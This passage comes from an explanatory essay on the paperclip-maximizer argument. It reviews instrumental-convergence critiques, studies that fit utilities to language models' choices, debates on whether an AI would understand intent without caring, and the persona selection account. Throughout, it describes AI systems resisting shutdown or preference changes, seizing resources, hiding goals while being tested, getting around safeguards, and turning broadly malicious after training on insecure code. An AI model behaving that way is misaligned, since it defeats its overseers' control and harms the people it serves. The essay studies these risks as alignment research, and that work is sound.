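He also finds that she is somewhat more likely not to want her desires changed, which supports one of Bostrom's claims. Wanting to keep her desires gives her no particular reason to stay alive, since dying doesn't change them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes even the claim that agents have reason to keep their goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue something it wants, because it no longer wants it. This argument is stronger when the agent changes its own goal than when it expects other people to change it, because in the second case it still has the goal while it decides whether to resist.

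The remaining bias is towards acts that give Sia more choices later, and here Gallow comes closest to Turner and colleagues. A commenter asked him to compare a plan of a million small steps with a plan that first improves Sia's technology and then takes 999,999 much larger steps. Each complete plan may be equally likely to beat the other. But if better technology opens up many more plans, the best plan overall is more likely to start by improving technology. This seems right when desires are random, but Gallow doubts that they would be, because an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something drawn at random. He also doubts that Sia must be indifferent to how she spends her time. If she wants to calculate the digits of pi, she may prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to turn humanity into computers.

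### How far would it go?

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that a catastrophe requires much more than a tendency to seek power. He wants money, for instance, because it would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that many agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control, and he finds no theorem that shows this.

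An earlier model by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen divides the universe into regions and gives the agent a utility for the state of each one. They prove that an agent that doesn't care about a region will strip it of resources whenever it can gain by using them elsewhere. If the agent cares about the region up to some limit, it will do so whenever the gain is greater than that limit. Thorstad thinks this is true and unsurprising, and compares it to how he grinds coffee beans every morning because he cares little for their welfare. The model doesn't explain why an AI would care so little about the region where people live. Thorstad expects designers to give that region a large weight, but this doesn't answer the accident version of the paperclip story.

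His objection to Turner and colleagues is more damaging. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can wander through but never leave, where all it does is count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the counting argument implies that most reward functions favor going there. One could accept this, but then giving the agent a Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. One could instead reply that a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

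A defender can reply that most goals people give an AI concern the outside world, and an agent that is switched off or counting sheep can't do much to change it. This argument is reasonable, but Yudkowsky and Russell make it informally with the example of fetching coffee, and the theorem adds little to it. How much the argument implies an agent would resist being switched off depends on the goal, since an agent with nothing left to do loses nothing by it.

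### What the paperclip conclusion still needs

To get from "maximizes expected utility" to the paperclip maximizer, one has to add at least these claims:

1. The agent cares about results in the world, and hardly at all about how it brings them about.
2. Its goal has no natural end, either because more is always better or because it counts nothing against a little more certainty.
3. Nothing else it cares about outweighs what it would gain by harming people.
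4. Seizing resources is cheap and safe enough to beat its other options.

The claim about results has the most support, because developers train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, which tends to favor whatever gets the task done. But an agent that cares only about results could still have the goal of making only ten paperclips. The claim that seizing resources would benefit the agent depends mostly on how capable the agent is and how well people defend themselves. The other two claims depend on what training puts into a system, which the mathematics of expected utility doesn't determine.

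## How consistent are language models' choices?

Anyone can give a language model thousands of choices and check whether its answers fit together, so researchers can use these models to look for the pressure towards consistency that Grace described.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and the models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers then turned the answers into utilities.

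1. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and counted how often the model chose each outcome.
2. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies a little from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$.
3. They looked for the means and variances that best reproduced the counts.
4. They tested how accurately these numbers predicted the model's choices.

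In step 3, the prediction for outcomes $x$ and $y$ depends on how far apart their means are, compared with how much their utilities vary:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

The model should choose $x$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For example, $z$ is 1 if a full paperclip drawer has a mean of 1, a pet parrot has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the drawer about 84% of the time. If the predictions are accurate for all the pairs, a single ranking accounts for the model's answers.

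The fit improved as models grew and scored better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The chance of circular preferences among three outcomes, as in the pizza example that makes a money pump possible, fell below 1% for the largest models. These models also valued a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, closer to the average value of its results, as expected utility requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

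Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems that nobody intended. They calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models disliked outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, but they also objected more strongly than less capable ones to futures in which their preferences had been reversed. The researchers note that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

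To compare amounts of different goods, they fitted a curve for the utility of $N$ units of a good:

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

If $a$ is positive, more is always better, so the good looks like a maximization target. But each additional unit adds less utility, and going from 10 units to 20 adds as much as going from one million to two million. If getting each unit also reduced the agent's utility by a fixed amount $c$, it would do best to stop at $a/c$ units, which is 100 when $a$ is 1 and $c$ is 0.01. The researchers chose a curve with no ceiling. It often fitted very well over the amounts they tested, but this is weak evidence about a model's preferences beyond that range.

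### Changing the question

A model's answer may depend on the order or wording of the options. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, so a model that always picks "A" comes out as indifferent between everything. The model still has the bias after averaging removes it from the utilities, and an agent at work usually meets a choice once, in one wording. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes a way to check for sensitivity to wording by rewording the same choice, for example by changing how one option describes the 100 people it saves.

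Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, changed the substance of the options instead. They reasoned that if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Starting from the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write "ladders" of seven versions of a statement, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. After checks by people and another model, they kept 100 ladders. They compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each.

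A consistent model should choose each rung at least as often as any worse one. A model that chose the seven rungs 10, 20, 35, 50, 48, 75 and 90% of the time would fail because 48 is lower than 50. Each model produced 3,000 sequences of seven percentages. The table shows how many passed for the six models that the researchers tested both with and without a step-by-step reasoning mode.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
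|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Across all 16 set-ups, including models that the researchers tested in only one mode, the average was 59.5%. Reasoning usually helped, but larger models weren't reliably more consistent. GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the larger GPT-5.4, and a model with three billion parameters did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues note that developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

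Their test is strict because one small dip fails a whole sequence, and most of the answers came close to a steady trend. It is also lenient because a model passes if it gives the same answer on every rung. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also the flattest sequences. Confusion about which rung is better doesn't fully explain the failures, since in direct comparisons the models ordered rungs of the same ladder correctly about 97% of the time.

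Models did worst on statements about religion and personal freedom and best on those about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing disagreements in their training text. Preferential gaps, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, could produce the same pattern. A model that can't rank two statements about religion still has to answer "A" or "B". It may pick the first statement over the second, and later pick the second over a slightly improved version of the first. Neither answer expresses a preference, so they don't contradict each other. Forced choices can't distinguish such a gap from a real preference.

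### Offering a model what it prefers

A paperclip maximizer that could earn paperclips by writing good essays would write the best essays it could. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models for similar behavior, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They fitted utilities to each model's forced choices between outcomes, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and translate from Chinese, as entries in a competition. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won, sometimes one from the top third of the model's own ranking and sometimes one from the bottom third.

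Three other language models judged the entries without seeing the prize. Leaving out ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The writing models did have room to improve, because entries written after they were urged to do well beat those written without urging 76.8% of the time. Telling a model it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse, and those entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no stated prize.

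Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent preferences in forced choices are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model elsewhere. This is fair for short writing tasks, though a model may not treat a sentence about a sponsor as a real chance to affect anything, and the exhortation may work simply as an instruction about what kind of text to write. Preferences inferred from decisions may be more useful. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had models choose actions with uncertain results and found that the preferences inferred from these choices described later actions much better than the preferences the models stated.

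### Tests from decision theory

In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes a more systematic approach. He starts from representation theorems, which prove that behavior satisfies certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective can explain it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is one of these, but it covers preferences between all possible lotteries, and a tester sees only a limited number of answers, so Andrews picks theorems that work with limited data. He sets out three tests and reviews what other researchers have found, but doesn't test any models himself.

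| Theorem | What the model has to do | What passing means |
|---|---|---|
| De Finetti | Give probabilities for related events | One consistent set of probabilities fits its answers |
| Afriat | Spend budgets on goods at different prices | Some utility function fits its purchases |
| Echenique and Saito | Spend budgets on claims that pay out in different circumstances | One set of beliefs and one utility function for money together fit its purchases |

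The tester doesn't need to know the right answers, and each test also measures how badly a model fails. For probabilities, the measure is the profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. If a model gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails, as in the earlier example, a bettor who stakes 50 cents against each side collects 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.7) = 65 cents and pays back 50 cents whichever side comes up, for a sure profit of 15 cents.

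Suppose a model has $10 to spend on clips and pens. When clips cost $1 and pens $2, it buys two clips and four pens. When the prices are swapped, it buys four clips and two pens. Each time it could have bought the other bundle for $8, so the first purchase implies that it prefers the first bundle and the second implies the opposite. The contradiction disappears only if we ignore alternatives that cost 80% or more of the budget, so the model scores 0.8, where 1 is fully consistent.

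In work by Chen and colleagues that Andrews reviews, GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on this score, better than people in comparable experiments. But the model only had to divide its money between two goods and faced few budgets, which makes it easier to be consistent. Other researchers found that language models often give probabilities that contradict each other, and one group constructed Dutch books and money pumps that exploited them. Andrews knows of no published result for the third test. He considers it an open question how much consistency emerges in larger models.

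In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models on the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. They found many violations, but fewer when a model reasoned before answering. With no other instructions, the reasoning models tended to choose whichever option paid more on average, such as a 10% chance of $100 over a certain $5. In detailed tests of one small model, Qwen3-4B, utility rose about in proportion to the amount of money, rather than leveling off as the logarithmic curve does.

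This is the closest any of these results comes to a maximization target, but there are reasons to be cautious about it. Language models are trained on many textbook problems in which the option with the higher average payoff is the correct answer, so the model may be repeating what it learned from them. When Tak and colleagues prompted the model to act afraid, it almost never gambled. The questions also test only which of two offers a model takes, not whether it would seek more money.

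Budget tests similarly can't show that a model has enough, because it is supposed to spend the whole budget. Afriat also proved that any purchases that pass his test fit a utility function that keeps rising as the amounts of the goods increase. Passing is therefore compatible with always wanting more, but it isn't evidence of it. Andrews stresses that consistency doesn't restrict the objective, which could just as well be to make 100 paperclips and no more.

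### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

The researchers on Anthropic's blog who doubted that AI would fail like a paperclip maximizer looked at models' mistakes instead of their preferences. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

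Bias is how far the average result is from the target, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. In the table, three agents each try twice to put ten clips in a box.

| Clips in the box | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, then 7 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 7, then 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 6, then 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The agent that always puts in seven makes the same mistake every time, as a system pursuing the wrong goal would, while the agent that puts in seven and then thirteen has the same amount of error but no consistent tendency. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of this formula suited to probabilities. For coding tasks, they compared which automated checks each attempt passed.

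In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety. They usually sampled at least 30 answers to each question. Their results are only indirect evidence about models released since then.

Their most robust finding was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models often reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as the others, but their errors varied much more. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence slightly in most cases. Averaging several answers reduced it more, but an agent often can't undo its actions and try again.

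The effect of scale differed between experiments. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

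The project grew out of a 2023 blog post by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper. He asked separate groups of people to rank AI models, animals, well-known humans and organizations by intelligence and by coherence, and found that people judged the more intelligent entities to be less coherent. One of his questions was how far the entity avoids being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". The survey measures opinions, and its questions don't distinguish between having one simple goal and working efficiently towards several, although a company like Google can have many goals and still be good at achieving them.

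### What critics make of the hot mess

RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this measure, the share of total error due to variance, does not capture coherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias counts as very incoherent, although it hardly ever goes wrong. A rock counts as perfectly coherent because its behavior never varies. A model can also reduce both its bias and its variance and get a worse score. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 9 to 4, total error falls from 18 to 5, but incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

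One of the paper's authors replied that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion, and offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", while the current text of the paper uses "error-incoherence". The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, criticizes the measure for combining at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

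Other critics think the experiments don't settle the conclusion even if one accepts the measure. Comparing attempts at the same question was meant to rule out difficulty as the explanation, but a model that reasons for longer may find a plausible case for more of the possible answers. Longer attempts would then end in more varied mistakes because of the question, whichever model was answering. The correlation between longer reasoning and more varied mistakes would still hold, but it would be weaker evidence that longer reasoning makes models less coherent. RobertM also thinks the experiment with small networks is almost no evidence about misaligned AI, because small networks miss the target from lack of ability, not because they are aiming at something else.

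A commenter on RobertM's post also gave a good defence of the paper. If an AI became very capable before it acquired the right goal, it should be good at pursuing the wrong one, so its failures should be consistent. Mostly inconsistent failures in capable models would therefore be at least slight evidence against this possibility. RobertM replied that an AI hiding its goal would look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. This objection is a serious problem for the defence if the AI knows it is being tested and has something to hide, but less so for ordinary mistakes in code or science questions.

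The method has a more basic limit as a test for maximizing. Measuring bias requires a target, so Hägele and colleagues used tasks with a right answer, a set of checks to pass or a lowest point to reach. A model that passes every check has no errors to analyze, so the measure can't show whether it would stop there or keep using resources to make sure it had succeeded.

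## Does understanding what people mean solve the goal-specification problem?

Unlike the tasks that Hägele and colleagues used, most requests don't come with a right answer. An office manager who asks an agent to restock the paperclip drawer wants the usual clips at about the usual price, with the rest of the budget left alone, and won't think to mention any of this. Language models now infer these unstated preferences easily, but whether that solves the goal-specification problem depends on three abilities.

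| Ability | What it takes | How an agent without it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what the manager meant | An accurate idea of what she wants | It orders 40,000 clips because she didn't give a number |
| Acting for what she meant | Treating what she wants as its own goal | It could explain that she wants about 100, but it is after clips, so it orders 40,000 |
| Continuing to do so under pressure | Keeping to her limits even if it then can't finish the task | It plans to spend under five dollars, finds no supplier that cheap, and charges the rest to another department |

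An agent can have any one of these without having the next.

### Would a clever machine see that the plan is absurd?

A 2013 MIRI guide to AI risk suggested that a superintelligence programmed to maximize human happiness might rewire people's brains to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. The psychologist Gary Marcus had imagined a similar machine that put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that such stories contradict themselves. Most of us would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed the jars, yet the machine proposing them is supposed to be too intelligent for anyone to stop.

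Bill Hibbard, another AI researcher, had made the same complaint in 2006. Yudkowsky had described an AI that learns to recognize happiness from pictures of smiling people and later fills the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected that this AI is clever enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

Loosemore's own argument goes further than Hibbard's.

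1. A machine able to overpower humanity would know a great deal, including how its own reasoning works.
2. It would therefore know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its information goes out of date and it has to cut its searches short.
3. When it announces the dopamine plan, its programmers tell it that the plan is the result of such an error.
4. To carry on regardless, it would have to treat its conclusion as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
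5. An intelligent system could not tolerate the contradiction, so it would redesign itself to take more account of context.

The third step is the weak point. The programmers' protest gives the machine a reason to change its mind only if it had believed something false. A machine whose goal is to produce a certain brain state can agree that its programmers hate the plan, wrote the goal badly and would like to rewrite it. Similarly, a chess program that learns its owner hoped to lose has no reason to throw the game. Knowing that it makes mistakes gives the machine a reason to check, perhaps many times, whether the drip produces the brain state, but no reason to want something else.

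Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in a 2013 essay whose title became a slogan, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Bostrom gave the same answer the following year. *Superintelligence 12* takes an example from his book in which people ask an AI to make them smile and it operates on their facial muscles. The AI knows that they meant something else, but its goal is to make them smile.

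Bensinger argued that programmers can't simply give the machine the goal of making paperclips in the way people mean. They have to install the goal in an early system, which doesn't yet understand people well enough to know what that phrase covers. They would have to use a rough substitute, which would stay in place as the system became smarter. By the time the system understood the phrase perfectly, it would have no reason to adopt it as its goal. MIRI's technical agenda compared this to people who understand that natural selection made sex pleasant because it leads to children, but still use contraception.

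### Checking with the programmers

Loosemore also suggested including code that compares the machine's plans with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called something like this "an extremely good idea" but worried that the machine might satisfy the check by rewiring the programmers' brains. Loosemore asked why it would rewire them before checking, when the point was to check first. In later discussion, he added that the machine wouldn't want to get around the check, because the check would be as much a part of its goal as anything else.

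This is a better argument than the one about contradiction because it no longer assumes that intelligence supplies the motive. But it requires the programmers to get the check right, including what counts as honest approval. The earlier agent that had to ask first could gain by talking the manager into saying yes. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 story about a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies, the user can press a button if he regrets the result, and the device avoids any future in which he presses it. A burning beam falls on him before he can reach the button, so the outcome scores very well.

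Loosemore expected a realistic AI to balance thousands of weak constraints at once, as he believed human brains do, rather than depend on a single check. He pointed out that about seven billion systems of this kind already existed. For such a system to settle on the dopamine drip, he argued, most of the relevant constraints would have to fail at once and independently of one another. A critic replied that highly intelligent people have favored forced sterilization, so balancing many considerations doesn't rule out terrible conclusions. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since constraints learned from the same data can all be wrong in the same way.

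Loosemore predicted what AI would look like better than his opponents did. Language models don't have the handwritten utility function that Bensinger imagined in an early system, and their behavior does depend on large amounts of context. But however a system got its goal, it can know what people mean without caring about it, and that is what goes wrong in the accident version of the paperclip story.

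### What language models changed

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claimed that GPT-4 should make people at MIRI more optimistic. His claim was about what he called value identification, which means having an explicit function that gives the value of any outcome about as accurately as an ordinary person would. This requires more than understanding human values, since a system that understands them might lie about them or stay silent, but it doesn't require caring about them. He argued that GPT-4 gives sensible moral judgments when asked, in a form that people can read and use. Many readers mistakenly thought he was accusing people at MIRI of having believed that AI would never understand human values.

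Barnett collected evidence that MIRI had expected this to be hard. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares had written that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", which might not match what humans intended, and that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. Barnett also pointed to Soares's diagnosis of what went wrong with Mickey's enchanted broom. He therefore thought MIRI had seen two hard problems, writing down a good goal and getting an AI to pursue it, but that its members now remembered only the second. He predicted that near-future AI systems would not fail dramatically at filling a cauldron.

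The replies, mostly from 2023, disagreed with Barnett about what the old arguments were about. Yudkowsky wrote that Barnett had missed a step, and that the essay about wishes was never meant to show that an AI would have trouble predicting what people want. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because people have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, using methods that are unreliable even for simple goals. Bensinger thanked Barnett for clarifying the difference between understanding values and having a usable function, but denied that MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem. Soares has long maintained that most of the difficulty is in directing a powerful system at any goal at all.

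Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language this well so early, before it could match people at science in general. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. If that had been right, AI that could understand a request would have arrived at almost the same time as AI too powerful to correct. One reviewer of Barnett's post, reflecting on how his own views had changed, wrote that people in this debate once thought only a superintelligence could extract human values in a convenient form, and that it would kill everyone before this was of any use.

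Barnett's evidence does weaken Bensinger's 2013 argument that developers would have to set a system's goal before it could understand what they meant. Developers can now train a system that already knows what "the usual price" means, while they can still correct it. But the evidence doesn't undermine the distinction between knowing what people mean and acting on it, as Barnett acknowledged.

Bensinger's side has a separate reason to expect that an AI will understand what people mean without adopting it as its goal. Training corrects false beliefs almost automatically, because a system that is wrong about chemistry or psychology makes worse predictions and fails at more tasks. It doesn't correct a wrong goal in this way as long as pursuing that goal earns the same reward as pursuing the right one. If every order in training is for about 100 clips and the budget allows no more, an agent that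 wants to please the manager and an agent that wants clips will behave alike and receive the same training.

It is also unclear how far a model's judgment can be relied on as a function to maximize. Suppose a model correctly rejects 9,999 out of every 10,000 harmful plans and rates the remaining one as excellent. An agent that considers ten harmful plans has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one the model rates as excellent. An agent that searches through a million harmful plans will find about 100, and will choose one of them if they score higher than honest plans. So the same function can be good enough for an agent that takes the first sensible plan and unsafe for one that searches hard for the top score. Barnett objected that nobody in the old essays had asked for better than human judgment. That is a fair reading, but ordinary people's judgment has never been tested by a search of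 that kind.

In 2024 Barnett restated his point more simply. He wrote that people on LessWrong around 2015 commonly expected an AI to follow an assigned goal rigidly to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. This version of the claim covers acting on a request as well as understanding it. It accurately describes how these models handle most everyday requests, but it poorly describes cases in which an agent has stated a limit correctly and then crossed it.

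### Would an over-literal system ever get the job?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". Their argument is based on how organizations adopt technology, so it requires no assumptions about how a system understands language. A new system has to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, where it could do great damage, and a system that took instructions too literally would fail at the minor tasks. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the clips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

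This is a strong reply to the version of the paperclip story in which an AI misreads an order. An agent that misread every open-ended request would soon lose customers. The argument assumes only that people who use AI notice obvious failures and dislike them, so it is hard to dismiss as wishful.

Testing works less well for faults that rarely appear. Suppose an agent ignores an unstated limit once in 10,000 tasks. It has about a 90% chance of completing a 1,000-task trial without ignoring the limit, but over a million tasks in regular use it will ignore it about 100 times. A longer trial would catch this fault, but no trial, however long, would catch one that depends on something the trial leaves out, such as a large budget or a chance to avoid being switched off.

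The smiley-face story was meant to illustrate this kind of fault. While the AI is weak, the easiest way for it to see smiling faces is to make people happy, so it appears to work. It changes its methods only when it can manufacture faces. One of Loosemore's critics made the point with a robot that has to get a banana past some guards as fast as it can. If it has no other means, it asks them nicely. If it has money, it buys the banana, and if it has a plasma cannon, it shoots the guards. The goal is the same throughout, so a trial without the cannon would not have shown that the robot would shoot.

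Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that people will raise the stakes gradually, so a fault that first appears at a new level will do only limited damage. They also discuss systems that deliberately behave well under testing, and regard deception as an engineering problem for developers to work on before and after release. The gradual approach is convincing where the steps are small and people check the results of each one. But competition gives companies a reason to take larger steps. A single software agent can also go from routine work to serious damage without anyone deciding to give it more responsibility, if it comes across a password that gives it more access than its users intended.

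The filter also selects only for acceptable behavior in the cases people check. An agent that understands its overseers but wants something else would pass as easily as one that shares their goals. Removing over-literal systems therefore solves a real problem, probably the one most retellings of the paperclip story describe, but it doesn't show which of these two kinds of agent is left.

### Reading requests as a written rule

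Learning from human writing isn't enough to make a language model interpret requests sensibly. A model trained only to predict text may respond to a request by writing more requests, because a page containing one request might continue with others. Developers train the model further to be helpful, and the largest companies publish documents describing the behavior they want.

In the versions of its Model Spec published in late 2025, OpenAI asks its models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, and to follow the most plausible interpretation. A model may think about what the user is ultimately trying to achieve, but it should not pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor imply. For long tasks, the model and the user should agree on what the model may do, what side effects are acceptable and when it has to stop and ask. The agreement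 must include a time or condition at which the work ends, which is the kind of limit that makes a narrow goal safer. OpenAI also rules out treating survival or gathering resources as ends in themselves.

Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to interpret what people want neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. The constitution also says that if Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one it was asked to fix, it should point them out but need not fix them.

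The office manager would expect most of this from a competent assistant. So when a model orders 100 clips and stops, it does so partly because its developers trained it to. Its behavior is therefore weak evidence about how AI systems in general would treat a goal, and a system trained mainly to score well on tasks might behave quite differently. But if developers can train a model to read requests this way, they have a practical answer to much of the order version. This leaves open whether the training gives the model a goal of its own or a character to play.

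The two documents describe what the companies want from their models, but the models don't always comply. Anthropic's constitution says that when Claude is working on its own and runs into an obstacle, such as a failed test or a missing permission, reporting that the task can't be done as specified is much better than getting around a safeguard. It also warns Claude against reasoning its way to the conclusion that a safeguard doesn't apply, which an agent can do only if it understands the safeguard quite well.

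## Fixed goals or an enacted character: what moves a language-model agent

Training that makes a model order 100 clips and stop may have given the model a goal of its own, or taught it to play a character who would do that. Many critics of the paperclip argument think the second explanation is closer to the truth. In their view, a language-model agent acts as a certain kind of person would, and its tasks are requests made to that person.

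### How a predictor of text becomes an assistant

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, set out this account in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*. They do not claim the idea is original. Applied to an agent with a job to do, the account is roughly as follows.

1. Developers train a model to predict how a text continues. A lot of text is about people who want things, so the model has to learn how people with particular aims behave. One story that an early, prediction-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to complete has Linda asking her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. David gives her a lukewarm reference.
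2. The model can now produce a great many characters, including real people, fictional ones and the AIs of science fiction. Marks and colleagues call these characters personas.
3. Developers write dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and adjust the model until the Assistant's replies are more like what they want. This favors one persona and fills in its traits.
4. A task arrives as a sentence in such a dialogue, and the model continues with what the Assistant would do. "Restock the paperclip drawer" is then something a helpful office worker has just heard from the manager, and the worker knows about the budget.

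On this view, when the manager next asks for a seating plan, the Assistant stops pursuing paperclips and works on the plan. Its character, rather than the goal, persists from one request to the next. The step of the paperclip argument in which the system keeps its goal therefore fails, at least for goals that arrive as requests.

The best evidence for an enacted character comes from experiments in which training changed more than it was meant to. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, though nothing in the training rewarded that. Marks and colleagues explain that a malicious person is more likely than a competent, honest one to slip security holes into someone's code, so the training made the Assistant more malicious in general. When researchers changed the prompts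 so that the user asked for insecure code, the wider misbehavior didn't appear. The model was writing essentially the same code, but the code no longer implied anything bad about whoever wrote it. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. Anthropic has found patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. Another group found a pattern in GPT-4o that strongly affected this kind of misbehavior and was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may make their account look stronger than it is, since patterns left over from the first stage of training may be the easiest for researchers to interpret.

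### The paperclip goal as a borrowed one

In one demonstration, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants. They also wrote the start of its private reasoning, stopping partway through a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued by saying the goal was to make paperclips, reasoned about how to keep this hidden, and then gave an ordinary, helpful answer.

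Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's training rewarded an interest in paperclips. They think the model knew that the Assistant was an AI and chose the secret goal that AIs in stories usually have. That seems right, and since the researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal, the result is little evidence of what Claude wants when nobody prompts it this way. But Marks and colleagues add that assistants early in their training sometimes express a desire to take over the world to maximize paperclip production.

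A goal that an agent adopts by playing a character can still cause harm. If an agent with access to a company's bank account played a paperclip maximizer, it would presumably buy paperclips. In this variant of the accident version of the story, the goal comes from the story itself, which suggests the unusual remedy of changing what models read. Tice and colleagues, whose work Marks and colleagues cite, found that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to a model's early training text made the resulting assistant behave worse, while adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

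### Goals that people can read

In 2023, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had reached a similar conclusion through a different argument, about language-model agents that keep their beliefs, desires and plans in text files. Their main example was Smallville, a simulated town where each agent had a written backstory and a growing record of what it had seen. A program fed important memories to the model, which wrote a plan for the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people to vote for him.

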